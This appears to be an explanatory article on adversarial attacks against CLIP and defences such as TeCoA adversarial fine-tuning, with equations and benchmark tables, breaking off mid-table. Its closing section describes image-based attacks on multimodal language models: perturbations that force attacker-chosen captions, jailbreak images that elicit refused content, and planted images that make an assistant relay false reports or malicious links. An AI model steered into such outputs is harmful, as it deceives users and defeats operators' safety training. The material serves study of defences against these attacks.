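# Adversarially robust CLIP and its use in multimodal language models

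## CLIP, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together, so the embedding of a dog photograph is near that of the sentence "a photo of a dog". Developers have since also used the image encoder as the visual front end of multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text.

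An attacker who knows that encoder's weights can change the label CLIP gives a picture by making alterations too small to notice. In 2023 several groups used the same method on multimodal language models and made them write whatever the attacker wanted about a picture. The main remedy is adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered in this way. TeCoA, a method from 2022, applied it to CLIP by fine-tuning the image encoder with the class names of a labelled dataset as supervision. Most work since then has tried to make CLIP robust while keeping the abilities that made it useful.

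### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They had started with a network that wrote out each caption word by word, but it took three times as long as a much cruder baseline to learn to recognise the classes of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. They then gave the network the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption, which made learning about four times more efficient than the baseline.

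In detail, each training step takes N pairs. The encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the computer works out the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine of image i and text j. The contrastive loss is then

$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

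The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image i among all N captions. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the true image for caption i among all N images. The loss decreases as the cosines of the N true pairs rise and those of the N² − N false pairs fall. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

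In the formula, τ is the temperature. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, so their exponentials differ little, and dividing the cosines by a small τ increases the differences. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable above that.

Zero-shot classification applies CLIP's ability to match images with texts to a dataset it never trained on. The user writes a short text for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds each one. The image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Wording has some effect on accuracy. The word "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and the default template added 1.3 points on ImageNet over bare class names. Averaging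 the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. The best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

The margins between classes can be thin. Suppose a picture of a cat has a cosine of 0.26 with the cat prompt, 0.24 with the dog prompt and 0.15 with the truck prompt. Multiplying these by 100, the maximum multiplier, gives 26, 24 and 15. Taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities below. The right-hand columns show the effect of lowering the cat cosine by 0.02 and raising the dog cosine by 0.02.

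| Class | Cosine | Probability | Cosine after the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.26 | 88.1% | 0.24 | 11.9% |
| dog | 0.24 | 11.9% | 0.26 | 88.1% |
| truck | 0.15 | 0.001% | 0.15 | 0.001% |

Without the temperature, the original cosines would give probabilities of 34.8%, 34.1% and 31.1%. The image embedding's angles to the cat and dog text embeddings differ by only a little over one degree. The temperature turns such small differences into apparently confident predictions, but it never changes which class ranks first.

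### The ℓ∞ threat model

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone has computed in order to make a model fail. For pictures, the usual rule limits the change to each colour value separately. If x is the original and z the altered version, then

$$\|z-x\|_\infty=\max_i|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

In the ℓ∞ threat model, an attacker may change every colour value in the picture at once, but none by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a multiple of 1/255. At ε = 1/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 119 to 121; at 8/255, anything from 112 to 128.

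*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible. At 4/255, which it calls the standard radius for ImageNet, a user who looks closely might notice something. At 8/255 and above, the artefacts become easier to see, though how easy depends on the model under attack.

Such small steps matter because an attacker can change every colour value at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. To a first approximation, moving each value by ε in its most harmful direction raises the model's loss by ε times the sum of the 150,528 absolute gradients, so individually negligible contributions can add up to a large increase.

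Researchers use the rule as much for convenience as to describe real attackers. It leaves out stickers, misleading written words and rotations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues did much to establish it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where they already named richer notions of visual similarity as future work. Researchers normally also assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, which is called the white-box setting. This assumption is reasonable for CLIP because OpenAI published the weights.

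Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP is much more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy when the source of the images changes, for example from photographs to sketches. This result is not evidence about how CLIP handles images that an adversary has optimised.

### PGD, APGD and AutoAttack

Finding the worst picture inside the ε-box exactly is out of reach for a network of this size, so attackers search for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

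1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point inside the ε-box around it.
2. Run the picture through the model and compute the loss. For zero-shot CLIP this is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.
3. Run the calculation backwards to the pixels. The result is a gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction that raises the loss.
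4. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection and θ for the model's weights:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

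In the cat example, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13 once cat and dog have swapped places. "Descent" is a slight misnomer, since the procedure increases the loss by descending on its negative. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The idea has held up well as a basis for training, but PGD proved less reliable for testing other researchers' defences.

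Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) to two causes. Its fixed step size is often wrong for the model being attacked, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident, so the attack stalls and the model looks robust. In one published defence for small images, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the attack work again. CLIP can have the same problem because it multiplies cosine similarities by 100. If the top class leads by 0.2 in cosine similarity, the runner-up gets a probability of about two in a billion.

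Their improved search, APGD (Auto-PGD), adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε and uses momentum in its updates. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled and the step size was not recently cut.

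Croce and Hein also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that does not care about scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With $z_y$ for the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For the cat, the loss is −(26 − 24)/(26 − 15), or about −0.18, and the raw cosines 0.26, 0.24 and 0.15 give the same value. The loss becomes positive when the predicted label changes.

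AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn, the gradient-based FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Any reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. Work on CLIP uses both ten rounds of plain PGD and a hundred rounds of APGD, and the PGD figures are less reliable.

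### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights θ that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs a few rounds of PGD on each batch against the current model, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The attack starts afresh on the next batch, using the new weights.

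In theory, adversarial training guarantees robustness on any image for which the inner maximum is small, because no permitted perturbation can then fool the model. But PGD only gives a lower bound on that maximum, so resisting PGD doesn't prove that a network is robust. The evidence for its robustness has to come from the failure of stronger attacks. Adversarial training has done well against such attacks, and Croce and Hein counted it among the few defences that nobody had yet broken.

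Adversarial training takes a lot of compute. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass, and each round of PGD adds one more of each, so a step with ten rounds takes about eleven times as much compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the usual overhead at five to ten times. CLIP's original training went through its 400 million pairs 32 times, or 12.8 billion image views without any attacks, and few groups have the compute to do several times that much work. Fine-tuning an already trained CLIP takes far less. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes over ImageNet with ten rounds of PGD, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for the original training. This largely explains why fine-tuning came first.

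Adversarial fine-tuning lowers CLIP's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. Schlarmann and colleagues tested four adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP on 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning. These versions averaged between 54.2% and 67.0% clean accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the original. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on a smaller dataset, and its average clean accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to between 40% and 51%, depending on the method.

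The cause of this accuracy loss is less settled than its existence. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity for robust classification than for ordinary classification, which suggests a real trade-off. Xing and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both point to overfitting to the single narrow dataset used for fine-tuning. If they are right, better data could recover some of the lost accuracy.

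### How fragile unmodified CLIP is

Without a defence, CLIP fails under small adversarial perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14, the large CLIP encoder that splits an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, using APGD on the cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses for 100 iterations each. Its average accuracy across 13 zero-shot datasets fell from 73.1% on clean images to 0.0% with perturbations of either 2/255 or 4/255.

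The attack reduces CLIP's accuracy to zero even on STL-10, an easy dataset of ten everyday categories, where its clean accuracy is 99.3%. On PCAM, where the task is to say whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, accuracy falls from 52.0%, about chance, to zero. A model that had only lost the information in the image would still guess right about half the time, so the perturbation must be steering CLIP towards the wrong answer.

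Unmodified CLIP still loses most of its accuracy when the radius is halved again. Xing and colleagues attacked it at 1/255, a single brightness level, with only ten steps of PGD, and its average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%. The remaining accuracy came mostly from datasets of broad object categories, with 14.7% on Caltech101 and 11.0% on STL-10, compared with 0.02% on a dataset of car models. At 4/255 the average was 0.09%. Because the attack was so weak, even these figures probably overstate the model's robustness. Wang and colleagues, who used the version of ViT-L/14 for larger images, measured 0% accuracy on all 15 datasets they attacked at 4/255.

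### From encoder to multimodal language model

LLaVA, an open multimodal model that most of the research on robust CLIP uses as its test case, shows how the weakness travels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from three parts. CLIP's image encoder comes first. It produces one vector for each patch of the picture, and LLaVA keeps this whole grid of vectors, where zero-shot classification would use a single embedding for the entire picture. Next comes a connecting layer, originally just one matrix, which converts each patch vector to the size and format of the language model's word embeddings:

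$$H_v=W\cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ stands for the patch vectors, $W$ for the matrix and $H_v$ for the converted vectors. The last part is Vicuna, a language model derived from LLaMA. It takes the converted vectors as if they were words in its prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Liu and colleagues first trained only the connecting layer, on 595,000 pictures with captions. They then trained the connecting layer and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and object positions, without access to the pictures. CLIP's weights stayed frozen in both stages.

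Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and used the CLIP encoder for 336 × 336 pixel images, which produces 24 × 24 = 576 patch vectors. According to *OnceSelect* (2026), which reuses this design, each vector comes from CLIP's second-to-last layer and has 1,024 entries, and the two-layer network converts it to a vector with 4,096.

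Freezing the encoder saves effort, but it also gives the attacker a known component. Every part of the model is differentiable, so gradients can be computed from the answer back through the language model, the connecting layer and the encoder to the pixels. PGD therefore works as before, with a different loss. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary CLIP encoder at 2/255. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 to 4.0. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, fell from 74.5% to 2.9%.

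## 2022–2023: adversarial fine-tuning guided by class names

Researchers developed adversarial training for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, which they trained on a dataset such as ImageNet and tested for robustness on new pictures of the same classes. CLIP has no fixed list. Its users can write a prompt for any class, and nobody can run adversarial training on every dataset they might bring. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) asked whether adversarial training on ImageNet alone could also make CLIP robust on data not used in that training, such as pictures of flower species or satellite pictures. They called this zero-shot adversarial robustness. The paper appeared in December 2022, and ICLR, a main machine-learning conference, accepted it as a poster for 2023.

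The training loss and the part of the model being trained both affected the result. For the loss, Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training).

### Why a new classification head loses the link to text

The usual way to turn a pretrained encoder into a classifier is to put one more layer on top of it, called a classification head. The head has a vector $w_k$ for each class k, and training learns these vectors from the labelled pictures. With $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of picture x, the probability of the correct class y is

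$$p_y=\frac{e^{\,w_y\cdot\phi(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_k\cdot\phi(x)}}$$

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs x to lower this probability and then adjusts the head and the encoder to raise it again. Each label is "one-hot", a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The label for a Persian cat therefore differs as much from the label for a Siamese cat as from the label for a fire engine.

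A classification head trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, and none is for a tumour or a specific aircraft model. To classify images into other classes, the user has to discard the head and go back to comparing image embeddings with text embeddings. But the text encoder was not used in the training, so nothing kept the image embeddings near those of the matching texts.

If training applied the same rotation to every image embedding and to the head's vectors, all the products $w_k\cdot\phi(x)$ would stay the same, and so would the loss. The text embeddings would not move, however, so the cosines between images and prompts could take almost any value. Real training starts from CLIP's weights and is unlikely to produce such a clean rotation, but the loss does not correct this kind of drift.

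The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the loss of CLIP's zero-shot ability under standard adversarial training to a broken link between image and text, and credits the TeCoA paper with identifying this first. In *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, a poster on this and related work, Mao and Yang (2023) argued that training against one-hot labels makes a model robust only on the task it was trained on, whereas the structure of language lets robustness carry over to new tasks. This is plausible because CLIP's text encoder places related descriptions near each other, so an image encoder that learns to place perturbed images of huskies near the word "husky" may also place perturbed images of other breeds near their names.

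### The TeCoA loss and one training step

TeCoA replaces the head's learned vectors with text embeddings. The text encoder $\psi$ embeds one prompt $t_k$ for each training class, such as "This is a photo of a clock", and these embeddings stay fixed. The score of class k is the cosine similarity that CLIP already uses for zero-shot classification:

$$f_k(\phi,x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Schlarmann and colleagues write the loss for a picture with correct class y as

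$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y,f(\phi,x))=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(\phi,x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(\phi,x)}}$$

and training searches for the encoder weights that keep it low on the worst permitted version z of each training picture:

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{TeCoA}}\big(y_i,f(\phi,z)\big)$$

This is the image-to-text half of CLIP's original contrastive loss, with the K class prompts in place of the captions in the batch. The printed formula omits the temperature. With unscaled cosine similarities and 1,000 classes, the loss could not fall below about 4.9, even for a perfect match, so it makes sense to read the scores as multiplied by 100, as in CLIP's own classifier.

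The cat picture from the previous section had cosines of 0.26 with the cat prompt, 0.24 with the dog prompt and 0.15 with the truck prompt. If these were the only classes, one training step would go as follows:

1. The trainer takes the picture and its label, "cat". The three text embeddings are ready, because they never change.
2. PGD perturbs the picture to lower its match with the cat prompt. Suppose this swaps the cosines for cat and dog, as in the earlier example, so that the probability of "cat" falls from 88.1% to 11.9%.
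3. The trainer computes the loss on the perturbed picture and runs the calculation backwards, this time to the encoder's weights.
4. The weights move a little in the direction that raises the cosine between the perturbed picture and the cat prompt and lowers its cosine with the dog prompt.

In step 4, the loss gradient for each cosine is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. For the perturbed cat picture, this gap is 0.88 for both the cat and dog prompts, compared with 0.12 for the clean picture, so the perturbed picture has about seven times as much influence on the update. The truck prompt has almost no influence because its probability is already close to zero.

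*TIMA* (2024), a later method in the same line, measures the effect of an attack by the logit margin, which is the cosine with the most confusing wrong class minus the cosine with the right one. A positive margin means the picture is misclassified. In step 2 of the cat example, the margin rises from −0.02 to +0.02. TeCoA's training is meant to bring the margin of perturbed pictures back below zero.

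### The experiments of 2022

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder that splits images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, for ten passes through ImageNet. They allowed perturbations of up to 1/255 and ran only two steps of PGD for each batch. They measured robustness on ImageNet and on 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

They also compared two ways of adapting the model. Full fine-tuning can update every weight in the image encoder, while visual prompt tuning freezes the encoder and learns a small set of extra inputs to feed in with every image. Prompt tuning trains far fewer parameters, but each training step still has to run the attack through the whole encoder.

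Visual prompt tuning gave more zero-shot robustness than fine-tuning when the loss did not use text, but fine-tuning gave more with TeCoA's text-guided loss. The geometry described above may explain this. A loss that ignores text can move the image embeddings away from the text prompts, and it can move them further when training can change more weights. Freezing the encoder limits this shift. A text-guided loss keeps the embeddings near the class texts, so fine-tuning can use its extra freedom to improve robustness. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

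Averaged over all 16 datasets, the approach raised robust accuracy by more than 31 percentage points over unmodified CLIP. The original model classifies only a few per cent of images correctly under attacks of this size, so the fine-tuned model still mislabels roughly two in three perturbed images.

ImageNet is one of the 16 datasets, so the average gain is not purely zero-shot, but this matters little because even if the gain on ImageNet had been 60 points, the other 15 would still average 29. On their poster, Mao and Yang reported a lower average gain over 16 datasets, 24%, and they did not explain the difference. Schlarmann and colleagues also point out that Mao and colleagues' test attack used the untargeted DLR loss, which is weaker than the version that targets particular wrong classes. Some of the images they counted as robust might have been misclassified under the stronger attack.

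*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which proposed a rival method called LAAT, objected that the experiments had shown TeCoA to be effective only under extremely small perturbations. That was true of the experiments, but later training at larger radii showed that the loss works there too.

### Results by dataset at larger radii

Those later results come from Schlarmann and colleagues, who in 2024 used TeCoA to train ViT-L/14, the encoder size used in LLaVA. Mao and colleagues had not trained an encoder of that size. The two versions, TeCoA² and TeCoA⁴, are named after their training radii of 2/255 and 4/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and under APGD attacks at each version's training radius.

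| Dataset | Contents | CLIP, clean | TeCoA², clean | TeCoA², attacked at 2/255 | TeCoA⁴, clean | TeCoA⁴, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used for training) | 1,000 varied classes | 74.9 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| Caltech | object categories | 83.3 | 80.7 | 70.2 | 78.4 | 60.9 |
| Cars | car models | 77.9 | 50.1 | 22.2 | 37.9 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny pictures, 10 classes | 95.2 | 87.5 | 63.7 | 79.6 | 37.1 |
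| CIFAR-100 | tiny pictures, 100 classes | 71.1 | 60.7 | 35.0 | 50.3 | 21.5 |
| DTD | textures | 55.2 | 44.4 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 16.4 |
| EuroSAT | satellite pictures | 62.6 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| FGVC | aircraft models | 31.8 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| Flowers | flower species | 79.2 | 51.8 | 27.6 | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic renditions | 87.9 | 80.1 | 58.8 | 74.3 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet-S | sketches | 59.6 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 54.2 | 34.2 |
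| PCAM | tissue samples | 52.0 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| Oxford Pets | cat and dog breeds | 93.2 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| STL-10 | 10 everyday classes | 99.3 | 96.1 | 88.7 | 93.4 | 74.3 |
| Average without ImageNet | | 73.1 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 31.9 |

TeCoA²'s robustness carries over to the 13 datasets not used in its training. It classifies 60.0% of their clean images correctly and 43.6% under an attack that reduces unmodified CLIP's accuracy to zero, so it keeps almost three quarters of its correct answers.

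How well the robustness carries over depends heavily on the dataset. TeCoA² withstands the attack on 88.7% of the pictures in STL-10, but on only 5.8% of those in the aircraft dataset. Some of the easier datasets are also closer to the training than "zero-shot" suggests. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S show ImageNet's own classes in other styles, so they are tested with text embeddings that TeCoA had trained against. PCAM has only two classes, and TeCoA⁴ scores exactly 50.0% on its clean pictures, which is chance. Its 44.0% under attack therefore doesn't show whether it can recognise a tumour, though this score raises the average for that column by about a point.

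Training at the larger radius helps modestly, and only under the stronger attack. At 4/255, TeCoA⁴ averages 31.9% on the 13 datasets, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA². At 2/255, it averages 42.3%, slightly below TeCoA²'s 43.6%, and its clean accuracy drops by a further 5.8 points.

On clean ImageNet images, TeCoA² reaches 80.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the CLIP model it started from, because fine-tuning gave it labelled examples of exactly these classes. Its clean accuracy drops by 27.8 points on car models and 27.4 on flowers, and it loses more than half of CLIP's already low accuracy on aircraft models. The drop is only 13.2 points on pet breeds, and ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog.

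### The loss constrains only the training classes

Schlarmann and colleagues attributed the performance drops on other datasets to the fixed set of texts in the TeCoA loss. Fine-tuning compares each picture only with the embeddings of ImageNet's class names. Because the picture's similarity to other texts does not affect the loss, fine-tuning can heavily distort the embeddings with respect to classes outside ImageNet.

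A made-up example shows the mechanism. ImageNet has a class for sports cars but none for particular makes. Suppose the picture shows an Audi, and fine-tuning changes its cosines like this:

| Prompt | In the TeCoA loss? | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sports car | yes | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Audi coupé | no | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BMW coupé | no | 0.26 | 0.27 |

If the scores of the other ImageNet classes don't change, the loss falls, because "sports car" now leads them by more. But on a dataset of car models, the image was classified correctly before and is now misclassified, which the loss does not reflect.

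The loss is low whenever the correct prompt leads the others by a wide enough margin, and many embedding directions satisfy that condition. Exact cosines with 1,000 different text embeddings could in principle determine the direction of a ViT-L/14 image embedding, which has 768 entries, but the loss doesn't constrain the cosines that tightly. Fine distinctions within one ImageNet class are especially vulnerable, which fits the large drops on cars and flowers.

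In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described the problem as overfitting and countered it by using the original CLIP as a second source of supervision. The concern persists in the field. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a group of methods as attempts to preserve CLIP's original image-text alignment during adversarial fine-tuning.

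The class names cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their own method, FARE, on the same images at the same radius but without class names, and it still lost 6.1 points of average clean accuracy, compared with 13.1 for TeCoA². So perhaps half of the loss comes from supervision with class names and the rest from adversarial training on ImageNet. The loss on satellite images comes from the adversarial training, since FARE's accuracy on them fell just as far as TeCoA's.

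### The length of the embedding is free

The TeCoA loss's other fault is that it ignores the lengths of the embeddings, which matters little for classification but a good deal for multimodal language models. The loss uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0), although the second is twice as long. Schlarmann and colleagues observe that multiplying the embedding of every picture by a different positive number would therefore leave the loss unchanged.

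The gradient shows the same thing from the trainer's side. Write $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\psi$ for the image and text embeddings scaled to length one. Then

$$\nabla_{\phi}\cos(\phi,\psi)=\frac{\hat\psi-\cos(\phi,\psi)\,\hat\phi}{\|\phi\|}$$

This vector is always at right angles to φ, so the loss can turn an embedding towards or away from a text but never directly changes its length. Updates to the encoder's weights will still change the lengths as a side effect, and no term in the loss corrects this.

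Changing the length of the encoder's output vectors doesn't affect zero-shot classification, which uses only cosines. A multimodal language model, however, uses these vectors without normalizing their length, and its connecting layer was trained on vectors as long as those of the original CLIP. If that layer is a single matrix, as in the first LLaVA, doubling the length of its input vectors doubles the length of its output vectors, and the language model receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

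In 2023 Mao and Yang warned that CLIP would become a single point of failure because the vision-language models LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP relied on its representation, and they concluded that securing its image encoder would be crucial. But their loss was designed for classification, and an encoder trained with it works poorly in a finished multimodal model. When Schlarmann and colleagues put one such encoder, TeCoA², into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else, the CIDEr score for captions of clean COCO pictures fell from 115.5 to 98.4. Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, fell from 37.1% to 24.1%.

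Either of the two faults could explain these drops, because distorted directions would also harm captions. The TeCoA loss acts on the single embedding that CLIP uses for classification, whereas LLaVA reads the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. The loss constrains the length and direction of those vectors only through their effect on the final embedding, so changes in length are only one of the problems that can arise when LLaVA uses a TeCoA encoder.

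Schlarmann and colleagues saw no easy way to correct the embeddings' distorted directions afterwards. For the lengths, they suggested retraining the part of the multimodal model that connects vision and language to work with the new embeddings. That would work, but every model that uses the encoder would need to be retrained this way.

### A better recipe for the same loss

Part of TeCoA's early weakness had nothing to do with the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues kept the formula and changed the training procedure:

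| Setting | Mao and colleagues | Schlarmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through ImageNet | 10 | 2 |
| PGD steps per batch | 2 | 10 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all weights, while AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. To check their settings, Schlarmann and colleagues trained a new TeCoA model on ViT-B/32, which performed better than the weights that Mao and colleagues had published.

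The new recipe did not need more compute than the original. Each PGD step takes about as much compute as the weight update. The original recipe runs for 10 epochs (complete passes through the data) with two attack steps and one update per picture, which makes 10 × 3 = 30 forward and backward passes for each picture. The new one runs for two epochs with ten attack steps and one update, which makes 2 × 11 = 22. It trains on fewer but harder examples. Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that two or three attack steps are known to be enough when training on ImageNet lasts 300 epochs, but that a short fine-tuning run might need a stronger attack to compensate.

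They changed several settings together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. They tested the learning rate separately, but with FARE's loss rather than TeCoA's. A rate ten times higher raised robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets from 48.6% to 44.4% and barely changed robustness on them. They chose the lower rate, giving up robustness on ImageNet, the training dataset, to keep more of CLIP's general ability.

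Comparisons with TeCoA now depend on whether it was trained with the original recipe or the new one. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used the revised settings for TeCoA in all its experiments, on the grounds that they perform better. If a method beats only the weights published in 2022, the reason may be the old optimiser and weak training attack used to produce them. The choice of training data can also make comparisons misleading. TGA-ZSR, a later text-guided method, was developed on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, its original set-up gives inferior results when applied to the full ImageNet.

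## 2023: attacks on multimodal language models through their images

An attacker who fools a multimodal language model can cause more harm than the wrong label a fooled classifier gives. The model can write a false news report, direct its user to a fraudulent website or, if a developer has connected it to other software, send an email. LLaVA and several similar models used CLIP's image encoder unchanged. Between May and September 2023, a series of papers showed how much control an attacker could gain over a model's output through the image.

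### Why a picture is easier to attack than a text

An attacker who changes a language model's text input has to replace whole tokens. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "car", so a gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement might help. Colour values in an image can change by tiny amounts, and the result after every step is still an image that the model accepts. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, call this continuous input far more susceptible to manipulation than discrete text tokens. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, write that attacks on text may need a person to try out prompts, while attacks on images can be fully automated.

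The search is the PGD of the earlier sections with a new loss. Write $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_m$ for the tokens of the text that the attacker wants, t for the user's prompt and δ for the perturbation of picture x. The attacker looks for the permitted δ that minimises

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p\left(\hat y_l\mid \hat y_{<l},\,t,\,x+\delta\right)$$

Each term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the next target token, given the target tokens before it. To ruin a caption instead of choosing one, the attacker replaces the target with the correct caption and maximises the sum.

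### Three aims and two kinds of victim

An untargeted attack aims only to make the model's answer wrong. This is the easiest aim, because any wrong caption will do. A targeted attack makes the model output text chosen by the attacker. A jailbreak image makes the model produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

In a jailbreak image attack, the attacker is usually the user, and the victim is the operator, whose model produces output it is meant to refuse. The changes to the image don't have to be hidden, so the attacker can alter it heavily. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi and colleagues used perturbation radii of 16/255 and above, while Carlini and colleagues set no limit.

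An attacker can harm users by posting an image altered to make an assistant output a chosen text. Someone who asks the assistant about the image then reads a false report or a malicious link as if it were the assistant's own answer. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, argued that this case deserved as much attention as jailbreaks. The attack depends on the image looking normal, so they used only small perturbation radii of 1/255 and 4/255.

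### Forced captions at 1/255

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo-9B, an open model that joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder to the language model MPT-7B. Extra layers inside the language model process the image vectors as it generates text, whereas LLaVA places these vectors in the prompt. The attack used 500 steps of APGD on COCO photographs and counted as a success only if the output contained the exact target.

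| Target caption | Success at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
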